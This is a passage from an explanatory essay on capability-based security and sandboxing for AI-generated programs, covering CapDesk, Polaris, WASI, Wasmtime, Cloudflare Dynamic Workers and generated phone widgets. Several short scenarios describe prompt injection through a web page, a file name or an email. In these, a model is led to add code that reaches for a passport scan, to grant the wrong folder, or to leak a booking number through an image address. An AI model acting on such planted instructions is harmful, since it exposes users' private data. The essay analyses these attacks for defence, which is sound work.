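Stiegler created CapDesk, a working desktop of this kind. It ran as a single program on a conventional operating system. Its applications, called caplets, were written in E, a programming language in which one object can use another only if it holds a reference to the other. A reference in E is therefore a capability. The user could grant a caplet access to a file by double-clicking the file, choosing it in a dialog or dragging it.

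Miller (2006) acknowledges two limits of CapDesk in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*. CapDesk held all of the user's authority so that it could divide it among the caplets, which meant that a flaw in CapDesk exposed everything. Any program the user started outside CapDesk also had its usual full access and could take over the account that CapDesk ran in. The benefit was that the user relied on CapDesk alone for protection from the caplets, rather than trusting each caplet to behave.

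E also let programmers divide authority inside a program. In CapMail, a mail program Miller imagined, a small startup part receives everything the user has granted and gives each of the other parts only what it needs, so a mathematics library can't read the address book. Miller calls mail the worst case among everyday programs because it needs a dangerous combination of permissions to do its job. The user would grant some of them, such as access to the mail server, once during setup. The receipt program has a similar problem, and a similar division would separate the part that reads the photos from the part that sends mail.

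The Combex DarpaBrowser of 2002, named partly after a company that invested in this work, was a more demanding test. It was a web browser caplet that could use a potentially malicious plug-in as its renderer, the part that turns a page's code into text and pictures. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed its security, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the review. Tribble also wrote papers with Miller, so the review was not fully independent. In 2006, Miller still described the browser as a security-reviewed proof of concept, not yet a practical browser.

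### Polaris on Windows XP

CapDesk could protect users only from programs written in E, and hardly any were. Stiegler, Miller, Alan Karp and Ka-Ping Yee therefore built Polaris at HP Labs, the computer maker's research arm. It ran ordinary Windows XP programs without changing them or Windows. Polaris created a separate, restricted user account for each program it protected. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, it did the following:

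1. It copied the spreadsheet to a folder that Excel's restricted account could use.
2. It started a synchroniser, a small program that kept the copy and the original the same.
3. It started Excel in the restricted account.

If the user then clicked "Open" inside Excel, Polaris detected Excel's dialog and put its own powerbox in its place.

Copying the file avoided three problems with adding Excel's account to the original's access control list. Some programs, including Word, write temporary files beside the document, so they would have needed permission to write to the whole folder. Users often can't change the permissions on a shared network drive. A crash could have left a permission in force after the program had stopped, whereas with copies the access ended when the synchroniser stopped.

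Excel never had permission to change the original file, but it had the authority to, because the synchroniser passed its changes on to that file. A malicious macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, could therefore still ruin that spreadsheet, but it could not read the user's other documents or install itself to run at startup.

Polaris also let the user name each protected program and showed that name in the title bar of the program's windows. Without this, a macro in Excel could open a file dialog on top of a Word window, and the user might pick a file thinking the dialog came from Word. Generated programs will need something similar, since a user may have several that look alike and no familiar brand names to tell them apart.

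### What the pilot users found

From June 2005, 15 people at HP Labs, 10 elsewhere in HP and some outside the company used an early version of Polaris. Most hardly noticed it. One executive used it for several days without problems before the developers told him it was on his machine. Several people ran viruses in protected programs and reported no damage outside the restricted accounts. People who always used a protected browser reported little or no spyware.

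These are the developers' own reports on a few dozen people, many of them colleagues, with no comparison group. They are decent evidence that a powerbox need not interfere with office work, but weaker evidence about security, because the viruses were not written to attack Polaris.

Shostack, in *Cool Tech At RSA*, praised Polaris after seeing it at a security conference, but linked to a December 2004 discussion of attacks on its isolation. Windows let any program send commands to another program's windows, so a program in a restricted account could make an unrestricted one act for it. The developers closed this hole in the version they released in June 2006, using a Windows feature that also stopped people from copying and pasting text between protected programs. They then had to find a way around that restriction.

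Other problems remained:

- Spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets worked poorly, because the user had picked only the first one.
- Many games didn't run, and nor did the encryption program PGP.
- Polaris did not limit network access, so a virus could send the document the user was editing to anybody.
- A user could open any file in the ordinary, unprotected way, and the program then had all her permissions.

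In 2006 HP had no plans to turn Polaris into a product.

The linked spreadsheets are a problem for the method itself. A person who opens a budget also means to open the files it depends on, but she clicks on only one file. Even in ordinary office work, then, choosing a file sometimes grants less access than the user intends.

### Buttons for the camera and location

A file chooser can't give an app access to the camera. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to cameras, location, text messages and the clipboard. In this design, an app leaves a space on its screen and the system puts a button there. When the user presses the camera button, a trusted component takes the photo and passes it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't delay the photo until the phone is pointing at something else.

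An app might try to trick the user into pressing the button, so the kernel activates a button only once it has been fully visible in the same place for 200 milliseconds, and deactivates it if anything covers part of it. An app can't press the button itself, because the kernel accepts only input from the real mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. Pressing a fake button drawn by an app grants nothing. An advertisement inside an app can't show a working button unless the app allows it. But Roesner and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest game could still use real location buttons as the circles in noughts and crosses.

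A simpler scheme would let apps draw their own buttons and have the operating system grant whichever request came right after a click. According to *Aware*, a 2017 paper on protecting cameras and microphones, a malicious app could exploit this by submitting its own request first when the user clicked in another app.

Roesner and colleagues examined 100 of the most popular Android apps in November 2011 to find out how often apps need access when the user isn't pressing anything. They counted 143 uses of resources such as the camera, location and contacts. Android at the time gave apps permanent access in every case.

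| When the app used the resource | Number of uses | Access that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after the user did something | 89 (62%) | One use or one session, from a button |
| At set times or under set conditions | 11 (8%) | A schedule that the user sets |
| At other times, such as when a text message arrived | 12 (8%) | Permanent access, in most cases |
| For something outside the app's main purpose, such as advertising | 11 (8%) | None, for the app to do its job |
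| Unclear | 20 (14%) | Unknown |

By their count, only five of the 100 apps needed permanent access to anything. They also examined 631 known security bugs in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Seventy of these concerned access to the user's own data and devices, and the design would have prevented 61 of them. Most of the other 561 were bugs that need different defences, such as memory errors.

The design also matched what people assumed. In an online survey of 186 people, most thought that an app couldn't use the camera or send a text before they pressed the relevant button. Most knew that apps could read their location at any time, but thought they shouldn't be able to. When shown an app that sends a text after a missed call, 62% wrongly believed that it couldn't send texts at any other time. The sample was 154 men, 31 women and one other person, and the survey didn't test whether people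 would press the right buttons on a real phone.

The prototype needed changes to the operating system's kernel. *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) later applied the same approach to unmodified operating systems.

### Where people use it now

Many people use a powerbox every day without knowing the term. When a sandboxed Mac app shows the Open dialog, that dialog is a powerbox. A web page that asks for a photo receives only the one the user picks. On Linux, sandboxed apps can ask for files through portals, which are trusted services that run outside the sandbox. The portals' file chooser works much like a powerbox, and a second service limits the app to the documents the user chose. Sandstorm, a platform for web apps, also has a powerbox. Its developers extended it to connections with outside web services in 2017, according to *awesome ocap*, an online list of capability projects.

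All of these work only if the program has no other way to reach the files. A Mac app that isn't sandboxed can show the same Open dialog and then read a file the user didn't choose.

### Generated programs, folders and Fridays

The method suits a generated program when the user can point to what she wants it to use. Suppose she asks for a program that straightens scanned pages. It starts without access to any of her files and receives only the scan she picks, so bad code can damage only that scan. Polaris had to work around existing programs that expected to open files by name, but a model can write a new program to request files through the powerbox from the start.

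But choosing a file doesn't specify what the program may do with it. Polaris let a program change any file the user opened, which makes sense for a spreadsheet she wants to edit. A program that makes straightened copies only needs to read the originals, yet she opens files the same way in both cases. For generated programs, a safer rule would be that "Open" allows only reading and the user chooses separately where the program may save.

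Folders are harder to grant this way. The receipt program needs a whole folder, including photos the user hasn't taken yet. She can pick the folder in a dialog, but she can't check what will be added to it later. If she keeps her receipts loose in her main documents folder, picking that folder also gives the program everything else in it.

On Friday, nobody may be at the computer to click. Polaris gave access only while its synchroniser was running, so it wouldn't cover a weekly job. Roesner and colleagues proposed a schedule button for recurring jobs, such as a backup every 12 hours. The user sets the time in a system-drawn control next to the resource's button and can withdraw the permission later in a control panel. The receipt program could work this way if the system stored the folder permission and started the program with it once a week.

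Sending the PDF exposes a larger gap, because Polaris left the network open. Roesner and colleagues deliberately did the same because they thought approving network access was too much to ask of most users. Both designs keep a program away from files the user hasn't chosen, but neither stops it from sending the chosen ones to a stranger, which is half of the protection needed for code that nobody has read.

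The remedy could be another powerbox. The program requests "a person to send this to", the user picks her accountant from her address book, and the program receives a capability to send files only to that address. Sandstorm's powerbox for web services suggests that the method can work for connections as well as files.

### When the request names no file

People who use a computer that generates programs may not expect dialogs at all. They might ask it to "send my accountant a PDF of my receipts every Friday" without giving a folder or an address. Something then has to work out what "my receipts" refers to, just as a shell has to find the file for "foo.txt". The shell can look up a file name by a fixed rule, but "my receipts" might mean a folder called Receipts, last week's photos or the emails from a shop.

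Roesner and colleagues did allow spoken permissions. Their system could listen for the phrase "Take a picture" and grant the app one photo. Like a button, the phrase is safe because it is fixed and the system's makers decided beforehand what it permits. A free-form sentence needs interpretation, which can happen in several places.

| What turns "my receipts" into a folder | What it has to see or control | If it is mistaken or misled |
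|---|---|---|
| The generated program | All the user's files | It can damage or leak any of them |
| A model that grants access itself | The names of her files, perhaps their contents, and the power to grant any of them | The program gets the wrong files, and she may never know |
| A model that suggests a folder for her to approve | The names of her files, perhaps their contents | She sees a wrong suggestion, and may accept it |
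| The user, in a dialog | Nothing beyond what the powerbox already has | She picks the wrong folder |

Letting the generated program search for the receipts has the same flaw as cp, because the program would need access to everything to find one folder.

A model could, at least in principle, grant the access. *delegation of authority from the systems programming perspective* (2022), a blog post on least authority, notes that a user can delegate her consent to an agent that makes these decisions for her. The model would then be part of the trusted computing base, as CapDesk was, but CapDesk only translated clicks into permissions by fixed rules, which reviewers could check. A model has to guess what a sentence means, and strangers can influence the guess. Someone could email the user an attachment and use its file name to claim that her receipts are in the folder with her passport scans. A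 model that reads file names while it searches might act on that claim.

A model that only suggests a folder can't grant access to it, but the dialog must show the folder's true name and contents, and the system must wait for a real click from the user. To make suggestions, the model has to read the names of the user's files, which are themselves private. The confinement that EROS offered would help, since a confined model could send its suggestion to the dialog and nowhere else. This works only if the model runs on the user's own machine, because the names would have to leave that machine to reach a model in a company's data centre.

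Approving a suggestion is also a weaker act than making a choice. When the user picks a folder from a list, she supplies information that the program didn't have. When she clicks "OK" under a folder a model picked, she may not have read its name, in which case the model has in effect granted the access. The dialog could reduce this risk by opening at the suggested folder, showing the pictures inside and requiring her to select it.

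The most cautious arrangement uses the model only to work out what kinds of things the program needs. From the sentence about receipts, it could produce a short form with spaces for a folder of pictures to read, a person to send the PDF to and a day of the week. The user fills them in through the system's own dialogs. The model receives her sentence but not her files or their names, so a misleading file name can't affect the form.

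This fits Miller and colleagues' argument in *The Structure of Authority* that nobody can work out a program's least authority in advance, because what it needs becomes clear only when somebody asks it to do something. With a generated program, the user makes such a request before the program exists, so the system can draw up the form before any code runs.

She has to make two or three extra choices to fill in the form, which is little work for a job that may run every week for years. It would be irritating for a program she uses once, but in that case she is usually at the computer and can select the file directly instead.

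The model can still get the form wrong. It might ask to read and change a folder of pictures when the job only requires reading them. The user can then pick the right folder and still give the program the power to delete her receipts, unless she notices the words "and change" in the dialog.

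## Pneuma: a desktop where every program is generated

Pneuma starts with no programs, whereas CapDesk and Polaris limited programs that people had already written. Evan Barke, a developer, presented it on the forum Hacker News in March 2026 in a post called *I built an OS that is pure AI*. The user types what she wants, such as a notes app or a game, at a prompt on a blank screen, and a program appears a few seconds later. Unlike the systems that draw a calculator with no arithmetic code behind it, Pneuma produces a program that she can keep, change with another request or share.

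Pneuma runs as an application on Linux, macOS or Windows, so it isn't yet an operating system in the usual sense. Barke wants it to run directly on hardware eventually, but he explained in his *Show HN* thread that few people would install a new operating system on his word alone.

### From a sentence to a running program

A request for a to-do list goes through these steps, by Barke's account:

1. Pneuma sends the request to an AI model, along with a list of common mistakes to avoid.
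2. The model writes a self-contained module in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many kinds of error.
3. The compiler turns the module into WebAssembly, a compact program format whose code can reach only its own memory and the functions its host supplies. This takes less than a second.
4. If the compiler finds an error, Pneuma sends the error and the code to Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, which can try twice more.
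5. Pneuma asks the user to approve the rights the program needs. A to-do list has to save its tasks, so it requests access to files.
6. Wasmtime, an open-source program that runs WebAssembly, translates the module into instructions for the computer's processor and runs it in a sandbox.

In *pneuma*, a post on Product Hunt, Barke gives a first-attempt success rate of about 90%. He doesn't explain how he measured it or how many programs he tried. The figure comes right after his description of compiler errors, so it may count any program that compiled as a success, even though a program can compile and still delete the wrong files. One commenter dismissed the retries as "duct tape", which is fair for programs that misinterpret the request, because a compiler doesn't check whether a program does what the user asked.

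Programs can call functions for drawing, input, storage and networking, but Barke doesn't explain how narrowly a user can limit each one. Another commenter asked whether a program that needs a web service gets full network access or something narrower. The receipt program's safety would depend on the answer. There seems to be no public documentation of Pneuma's permissions, and no announced later version. Wasmtime's public documentation does show what a desktop like Pneuma could enforce.

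### What a WebAssembly program can reach

An ordinary program can call the operating system at any moment, so a sandbox around it has to catch the calls it shouldn't make. WebAssembly has no instruction for calling the operating system. Wasmtime's *Security* describes the main limits:

- **Memory.** The program gets its own block of memory, and every address in its code is a position within that block. If the program tries to use a position past the end, Wasmtime stops it.
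- **Jumps.** The program can jump only to known places in its own code. It also can't overwrite the record of where each function should return to, which many older attacks relied on.
- **The outside world.** The program can call only the functions that the host has explicitly linked to it. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the program can't open any.

Even a function that looks harmless, such as printing text, can give a program more authority than the host intended. Some terminals, the windows that display output from command-line programs, treat certain character sequences as commands to write a file or run something. A program allowed only to print text might use these sequences to escape its limits, so Wasmtime converts them into inert text.

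Rust suits this arrangement because it compiles directly to WebAssembly. Python and JavaScript usually need a whole interpreter inside the sandbox, as *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (2026) explains. The same article describes WebAssembly as a better sandbox than JavaScript engines, which are extremely complicated and hard to build into other software.

### Files and connections in WASI

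A program that can only compute isn't much use, so the host has to supply some functions. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a public standard for such functions, covering files, clocks, network connections and the like. Barke mentions Pneuma's own functions but not WASI, which does the same job and has published rules.

According to WASI's *Security*, a program starts with no access to anything outside itself. The host grants access to a folder by opening it before the program starts and giving the program a handle, which the program must use to access any file in the folder. WASI's design document adds that handles are unforgeable and that a program can get one only if something else passes it one, which makes a folder handle a capability.

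Network access used to work in a similar way. In WASI 0.2, a program passed a network handle with each request to open a connection. A comment in Wasmtime's code describes this handle as a placeholder, because Wasmtime checks network permissions in a separate record. WASI 0.3, released on 11 June 2026, removed the handle. The host now grants network access to a whole component, which is WASI's unit of software.

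This is simpler for programmers, but access is ambient within a component. If the component has network access, every part of it can use the network, including a library that only reads photos. A builder can avoid this by splitting the receipt program into separate components, as Miller proposed for CapMail, and giving network access only to the one that sends the PDF.

### Stopping a program that never finishes

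A generated program may contain a loop that never ends. Wasmtime can give the program a budget of fuel, which it uses at roughly one unit per instruction, and stop the program when the fuel runs out. In an example from Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, a program gets 10,000 units for each Fibonacci number it calculates, and the numbers get larger until one calculation runs out of fuel.

A program given the same input and the same amount of fuel normally stops at the same instruction every time, however busy the computer is, so the failure is easy to reproduce. Wasmtime can also stop programs after a set amount of time. Using this time limit slows programs by around 10%, which is less than fuel does.

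Fuel limits a program's processor time, much as a key to a meter did in KeyKOS, but it doesn't limit what the program does with its permissions. A program can delete a folder with very few instructions, because most of the deletion code runs in the host's function. A program that runs out of fuel while writing a PDF may leave an incomplete file, so the host shouldn't send anything until the program has finished.

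The host can pause a program instead of ending it. That would suit the receipt program, which might need more fuel than usual in the week after a long business trip. Barke doesn't say whether Pneuma uses fuel.

### A permission list for the receipt program

In the style of WASI, the receipt program's permissions could fit in a short list:

| Name the program uses | What it refers to | What the program may do |
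|---|---|---|
| `receipts` | The user's Receipts folder | List and read files |
| `output` | A new, empty folder | Create and write files |
| `clock` | The computer's clock | Read the date |
| `send_to_accountant` | A function in the host | Send one PDF a week |
| `fuel` | A computing budget | Run 10 billion instructions each Friday |

WASI has no standard function for sending a file to an accountant, so the desktop's builder would have to write it. The host stores the accountant's address and the mail password, and starts the program on Fridays. The program has no general network access.

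Suppose the model read a web page with a planted instruction and added code that looks for a passport scan. The scan is in a folder next to the receipts.

1. The program calls the host's function for opening files. It supplies its handle to `receipts` and the path `../Passport/scan.jpg`, in which the two dots mean the folder above.
2. The function follows the path from the Receipts folder and finds that it leads outside.
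3. The function returns the error "not permitted" and doesn't open the scan.
4. The program either deals with the error or stops.

Under the WASI file rules, as reproduced on the code site Rust Digger, a path also fails if it starts from the top of the disk or goes through a link inside the folder that points outside it. Trying to change a receipt would fail too, because the handle is read-only.

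Some hosts distinguish between failures where the program never had permission and failures where the operating system refused the request. A WebAssembly runtime for Erlang, documented on Hex, returns a different error for each. A desktop could use the difference to explain to the user what went wrong.

Pneuma automatically sends compiler errors back to the model, which is harmless because the program hasn't run yet. If a desktop did the same when it refused a program access to a file, the model might "fix" the receipt program by requesting the whole documents folder, and the user, who wants her PDF, might approve. If the receipt program tries to open a passport scan and the desktop refuses, the desktop should instead tell the user in plain words, since the attempt may be the only sign that somebody has tampered with the program.

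### Permission to contact an address

A less careful builder might replace `send_to_accountant` with permission to contact the user's mail server. If the program also had her password, it could then send her receipts to anyone. Hex's *Security model*, which covers the same Erlang runtime, warns that a network permission only filters addresses. The program can send anything it has read to an allowed address. Permission to contact every address also covers services on the user's own computer, which may accept requests from any program running there.

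Under WASI's proposal for network connections, hosts should deny all access by default and grant it as narrowly as possible. For example, omnifs' *Capabilities and security* describes plug-ins that run in Wasmtime and come with a list of the websites they need and the names of the passwords they use. The host adds the passwords to the plug-ins' requests.

A list of allowed websites keeps a buggy plug-in from contacting an unlisted server, but it is weaker against an attacker. A plug-in with permission to contact GitHub, which hosts code for millions of people, might be able to post the user's data to an attacker's account there. A function that only sends one kind of file to one person doesn't have this problem, but somebody has to write that function.

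### Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers

Cloudflare, which runs servers for many websites, lets developers give generated code this kind of function. Developers run programs called Workers on Cloudflare's servers, and a Worker can create others, called Dynamic Workers, from code that a model has just written.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* explains that a new Worker by default inherits the network access of the one that created it, which is usually the whole public internet. A developer can block all connections by setting `globalOutbound` to `null`, as Cloudflare's introductory example does. A developer who forgets this may not notice, because the generated program works just as well with an open connection. WASI's default is better for code that nobody reads, because a program with a missing permission fails and somebody has to fix it.

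With the network off, the developer can supply bindings, which are connections to chosen services. Cloudflare's *Egress control* calls this the most secure way to design a sandbox. The developer could give the receipt program one binding that lists and reads receipts and another that sends a PDF. The developer can also attach fixed details to a binding, such as the accountant's address, so that the generated code calls the binding's functions without handling those details. Similarly, a KeyKOS program could use a key but not change the number stored in it.

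Bindings only work with code written to use them. For older code that makes ordinary web requests, Cloudflare offers a gateway that receives every request first and can block it, record it or add a password. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the gateway adds a secret token to requests for a single website without exposing the token to the generated code. But the example also forwards requests to every other website, so a developer who copied it unchanged would let the program send the user's data anywhere.

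Cloudflare also promotes Dynamic Workers for AI agents. In what it calls Code Mode, an agent writes one program that uses several services instead of calling each service in turn. Each run gets a new Worker and, by default, 30 seconds to finish. Cloudflare says Code Mode can cut the text the model has to process by up to 80%. It may also improve security, because text that only the program handles can't mislead the model, although anything the program returns to the model still can.

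A Pneuma user approves each program's rights herself, whereas with Cloudflare a developer decides them in advance. A developer is better able to write a narrow function for sending receipts, but the user has to trust the developer's choices and put her receipts on a company's servers, where the Worker can reach them.

### Programs that send data to each other

Pneuma's programs can exchange messages, so a user with a program that fetches exchange rates doesn't need to build the same feature into her receipt program. Messaging also lets two programs do together what neither has permission to do alone.

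For instance, the receipt program might have access to the Receipts folder but not the network, while the exchange-rate program has access to the network but no files. The receipt program needs to convert a hotel bill from euros, and the model writes careless code that sends the whole text of the bill to the exchange-rate program, which includes it in a request to a website. The bill has left the computer even though both programs stayed within their permissions, because together they had all three corners of Komoroske's iron triangle.

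Access can also pass in the other direction. If the receipt program responds to requests from any program, a game with no permission to read files could get a list of last month's purchases from it. The receipt program would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

A desktop can prevent most of this by treating a connection between two programs as a separate permission. The receipt program would need a handle to the exchange-rate program before sending it anything. Miller and colleagues relied on the same rule when they argued that capabilities don't spread uncontrollably. Barke doesn't explain whether Pneuma asks the user before two programs connect.

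Approving each connection separately isn't enough, however, because data can pass through a chain of programs, such as from the receipt program to the exchange-rate program and on to a third. If thirty programs can all message each other, any one of them may be able to obtain or send out anything the group can reach. The desktop should therefore show the user everything that connected programs can reach together.

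The desktop can also limit what a message contains. An exchange-rate program needs only an amount and two currencies, and a host that accepts nothing else would block the text of the hotel bill. A malicious program, though not a merely careless one, could still hide a little data in the amounts it asked about.

Programs can also pass handles to each other. Under WASI, the receipt program could give another program a handle to a single PDF. This is safer than letting the other program read the whole folder, but the list of permissions the user approved would no longer show everything the other program can reach. A desktop would have to record such transfers to show her an accurate list or revoke the access.

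### Edited and downloaded programs

Users can change a Pneuma program by asking, as in Barke's example of making the paddles pink in a game of Pong. The new version contains code that nobody has read, but if users had to approve every permission again after a colour change, they would soon learn to click without reading. A reasonable rule would let an edited program keep its permissions and require approval only for new ones. The limits are enforced outside the program's code, so the new code can't get past them. It can still misuse the permissions it keeps, for example by overwriting the old version's saved files.

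Pneuma also has a store where people share programs, with an open community section. Barke plans an official section for established companies. He doesn't mention any checks on what people upload.

A user knows less about what a downloaded program should need than about what a program she requested should need. If she asked for a receipt organiser, she knows that it should need one folder and one recipient, but all she knows about a stranger's program is the description the stranger wrote. WASI helps a little because, since version 0.2, each component has listed in its program file the kinds of functions it needs. A store could display that list instead of relying on the author's word. But a backup program and a program that steals files might both need to read a folder and use the network.

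### Bugs in Wasmtime and the host's functions

All of these limits depend on Wasmtime, the functions the host supplies and the underlying operating system, which together make up the trusted computing base. Abbadini, Beretta and colleagues (2023) describe how a bug in just one file function could let a program read a folder that the host never gave it. They suggest adding a check in the Linux kernel so that such a bug alone wouldn't expose the files.

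In April 2026 Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws, three times as many as they had announced in all of 2025. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the team found 11 of them in three weeks with AI tools. Two of the flaws were critical and could let a program escape the sandbox. One was in Winch, the newer of Wasmtime's two compilers. The other was in Cranelift, but only on 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in current Macs. Pneuma runs on Macs, so it would have been exposed if it used Cranelift in an affected version of Wasmtime.

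Researchers had formally verified the Cranelift rules that contained this flaw, but nobody had updated the verification after the compiler changed in Wasmtime 32. The team found the same bug when they updated it. A proof applies only to the version of the code it was written for, and Wasmtime changes much more often than a kernel such as seL4.

Three of the other flaws were in the code that passes text between components, which a desktop might well use for messages between generated programs. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260423100* (2026) describes a separate denial-of-service flaw in a function the host supplies for web requests. An attacker could trigger it by adding too many header fields, the lines of information sent with a request. Barke writes that a crash in one Pneuma program can't bring down the system. That is reasonable to expect when the program itself crashes, but a bug in a host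 function can crash the host and every program running in it.

Someone who uploads a program to the store could search for such flaws with the same kind of AI tools that Wasmtime's developers used. A program that escaped its sandbox would have the same access to the computer as Pneuma. On a desktop where Pneuma runs as an ordinary application, that could include nearly all of the user's files, unless Pneuma itself runs in a sandbox.

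## Nothing and Android 17: generated widgets on phones

On an Android phone, a program that escaped from a sandbox like Pneuma's would still be inside Android's own sandbox. Two companies now offer generated widgets on phones with this protection. Widgets are small home-screen panels that show things like the weather or the next meeting. Nothing, a phone maker, has an AI model write the code for each widget. Google, which develops Android, has its model Gemini design the widget's appearance and fetch the information it shows.

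### Android's permission categories

Each Android app has its own user number, so it can't normally open another app's private files. To use something shared, such as the camera or the contact list, an app needs the matching permission. Android asks the user before granting the most sensitive permissions, including location, contacts and the camera. It grants others, such as network access, without asking when the user installs the app.

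The categories are broad. Bayton's *Nothing Widgets*, an entry in a database of Android system apps, lists 35 permissions for Nothing's ordinary widget app and gives Android's explanations of many of them. An app with permission to read the calendar can read, save or share every event on the phone. A widget that counts down to the next meeting can therefore read years of appointments. One much narrower permission covers only the photos and videos that the user selects, so it works like a powerbox.

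Android's explanation of the network permission warns that an app can send data to the internet without it, through the browser or other apps. For example, an app might open a web page whose address contains a phone number from the user's contacts. Withholding the network permission blocks the most direct way to send data, but a builder also has to consider what a widget can get other apps to do.

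### Essential Apps, from alpha to Nothing OS 5.0

Nothing calls its generated widgets Essential Apps. It launched an alpha version in September 2025, together with Playground, a website where people share the apps they make. TechCrunch's *Nothing launches AI tool for building mini apps using prompts* reported that the company wasn't yet allowing full-screen apps because the technology wasn't mature enough.

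A wider test, the beta, followed in February 2026 for people with a Phone (3), Nothing's most powerful model. According to heise online's *Nothing Phone (3)*, a user described the widget in English on the website and received it a few minutes later. She could also read and edit the code, though few people are likely to. In its announcement of the beta, Nothing set out what the widgets could use:

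| Status in February 2026 | Access |
|---|---|
| Fully supported | Location, calendar (read only), contacts |
| Due in a system update later that month | Activity recognition, usage statistics, sensor data, weather |
| Held back | Camera, microphone, network fetching, notifications, vibration, calling, Bluetooth |

The company wrote that the features it held back already existed but weren't ready for a stable release. The limits seem to have been looser than the list suggests. Thanish's *Playground and Essential*, a guide by a member of Nothing's online community, lists vibration as ready to use in the beta and mentions work to make data fetching smoother. Android Authority described a shared widget called Vista that shows new works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art every 15 minutes. Vista may come with a stock of pictures, but it more likely downloads them. If so, the February list shows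 what Nothing officially supported, though some widgets could already reach the network.

In July 2026 Nothing released an app for building widgets on the phone, at first for people who already had access to the web version. The builder is also part of Nothing OS 5.0, the company's version of Android 17. Diaz (2026), in *Beta no more*, reported the general release for the Phone (3) on 13 October.

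Nothing doesn't appear to have published an updated list of permissions for this release, so it is unclear which of the camera, microphone, network, Bluetooth and calling, if any, widgets can now use. The new system does give users more information about what the phone is doing. According to *Nothing unveils Nothing OS 5.0 built on Android 17* (Siddiqui, 2026), Android 17 shows when an app is using the camera, microphone or location. Android Central's *Nothing OS 5 hands-on* describes a yellow icon that appears whenever AI is processing data. But a finished widget can be ordinary code with no AI in it, so the icon might not appear when the widget reads the user's contacts.

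### Separate permissions or a shared host

The company also hasn't explained whether each widget has its own permissions or all widgets share those of one host app. Gadget Hacks' *Android 17 Widgets Explained* refers to a "controlled sandbox" but doesn't describe how it works.

If every widget is a separate Android app, Android can enforce different permissions for each one. A birthday widget can have access to contacts without a noughts-and-crosses game getting it too, and the user can withdraw either widget's permissions in the phone's settings.

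If one host app runs all the widgets, Android treats them as a single app. Once the user allows the host to read her contacts for the birthday widget, Android no longer prevents the game from reading them, so the host has to. This makes the host part of the trusted computing base. A widget that escaped the host's restrictions would have every permission the user had granted for any widget, although Android would still keep it out of other apps' private files. Android's permission settings would also be less useful, because withdrawing the host's access to contacts would break the birthday widget as well as cutting off any suspicious one.

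The permissions of Nothing's ordinary widget app include the three that the beta supported, as well as activity recognition, usage statistics and weather. This is consistent with generated and ordinary widgets sharing a host, but it is weak evidence because a phone maker's own clocks, calendars and step counters need much the same access.

### The receipt program in Nothing's advertisement

Nothing's *Our first step towards an AI native operating system*, the launch post for the alpha, gave three examples of what people could create. The first was an app that would collect receipts from the phone's photos and export a PDF every Friday, which is most of the receipt program. Five months later, the beta still lacked much of what such a program needs:

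| Part of the job | In the February 2026 beta |
|---|---|
| Read the photos of receipts | No access to the photo gallery; Thanish lists a gallery picker as "coming soon" |
| Save a PDF | No permission to write files among those Nothing listed |
| Run on Fridays | No schedule mentioned, though widgets could update themselves |
| Send the PDF to the accountant | Network fetching held back |

Users could upload pictures to the builder only for use in a widget's design. A gallery picker would cover only receipts that have already been photographed, so the program needs lasting access to one album to read next week's receipts.

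The advertisement promised only to export the PDF, so the program could work without network access. It could read one album, save the file and show a reminder on Friday, and the user could then send the PDF from her own mail app. This would take her a few seconds each week, which seems reasonable to avoid giving network access to code that nobody has read.

Nothing's beta officially excluded network access, one of the three parts of Komoroske's triangle, along with private data and untrusted code. But the company presented this as a stability measure and planned to add network fetching later, which would bring all three together.

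Nothing's plans also include a safer way to supply online information. With the planned weather function, the phone's system can fetch the forecast and pass it to the widget, so the widget needs no connection of its own. Thanish's guide mentions similar plans for news feeds, flights and sports fixtures. These functions could still leak data. If a widget can choose any address for a news feed, it can send out a contact's phone number by including it in the address. Limiting widgets to a fixed list of feeds would prevent this.

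Some data leaves the phone before a widget exists. Under Nothing's *Privacy policy* (2025), the company collects users' requests, the generated code and session records, and shares some personal data with Anthropic's Claude. If a user types her accountant's name and address into a request, Nothing receives them, and Anthropic probably does too, even if the finished widget has no network access.

### Create My Widget: a description instead of a program

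Google announced Create My Widget in May 2026 as part of Gemini Intelligence, a set of AI features for recent Android devices. It planned to release them in stages, starting that summer with the latest Samsung Galaxy and Pixel phones. A user might ask for a widget with three high-protein recipes a week, or a weather widget that shows only wind speed and rain. Android Authority's *Can't find the perfect widget* (2026) explains that users can have a widget changed until it suits them.

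According to McCullough's *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (2026), the widgets use RemoteCompose. RemoteCompose is Google's format for describing what a screen should show. Software creates a document in this format, and a separate program called a player draws it on the phone. nullkdev's developer guide, *Getting Started*, compares writing a document to writing a template, then freezing it and shipping it to a device. The format was still in alpha in November 2026, so details may change.

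Android Developers' *remote compose* (2026), the release notes for the format, shows that a document can:

- arrange text, shapes and pictures, animate them and let the user scroll
- calculate with numbers, text and the current time, so that a countdown keeps running without new data
- change its own stored values when the user taps something
- show a picture from a web address
- ask the app that displays it to carry out a named action
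- trigger a request that an app has prepared in advance

The notes don't describe any operation for reading contacts, opening a file or turning on the microphone. If Gemini misunderstands a request, the resulting document may show the wrong forecast or an unreadable layout, but it can't delete the user's photos by itself.

This protection comes from Google limiting what the model can express. The phone maker Nothing instead lets a model write general code and then limits what that code can reach. Even a WebAssembly program can process data however its author likes, whereas a RemoteCompose document mostly contains drawing instructions. A host can also inspect the document before showing it, which is much easier than predicting everything that general code will do. It could, for example, refuse a widget that contains a picture from an unfamiliar website.

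### Pictures and buttons as ways out

Pictures loaded from the web could leak the user's data. Suppose Gemini reads a malicious email while collecting information for a travel widget, and instructions in the email cause it to add a picture whose address contains the user's booking number. When the player requests the picture, the server at that address receives the number, even if the widget has no other network access. Google can prevent this by loading pictures only from approved addresses, or by having its own software supply them. The release notes describe "profiles" that limit which operations a document may use, including one for widgets, but Google hasn't explained which pictures Create My Widget allows.

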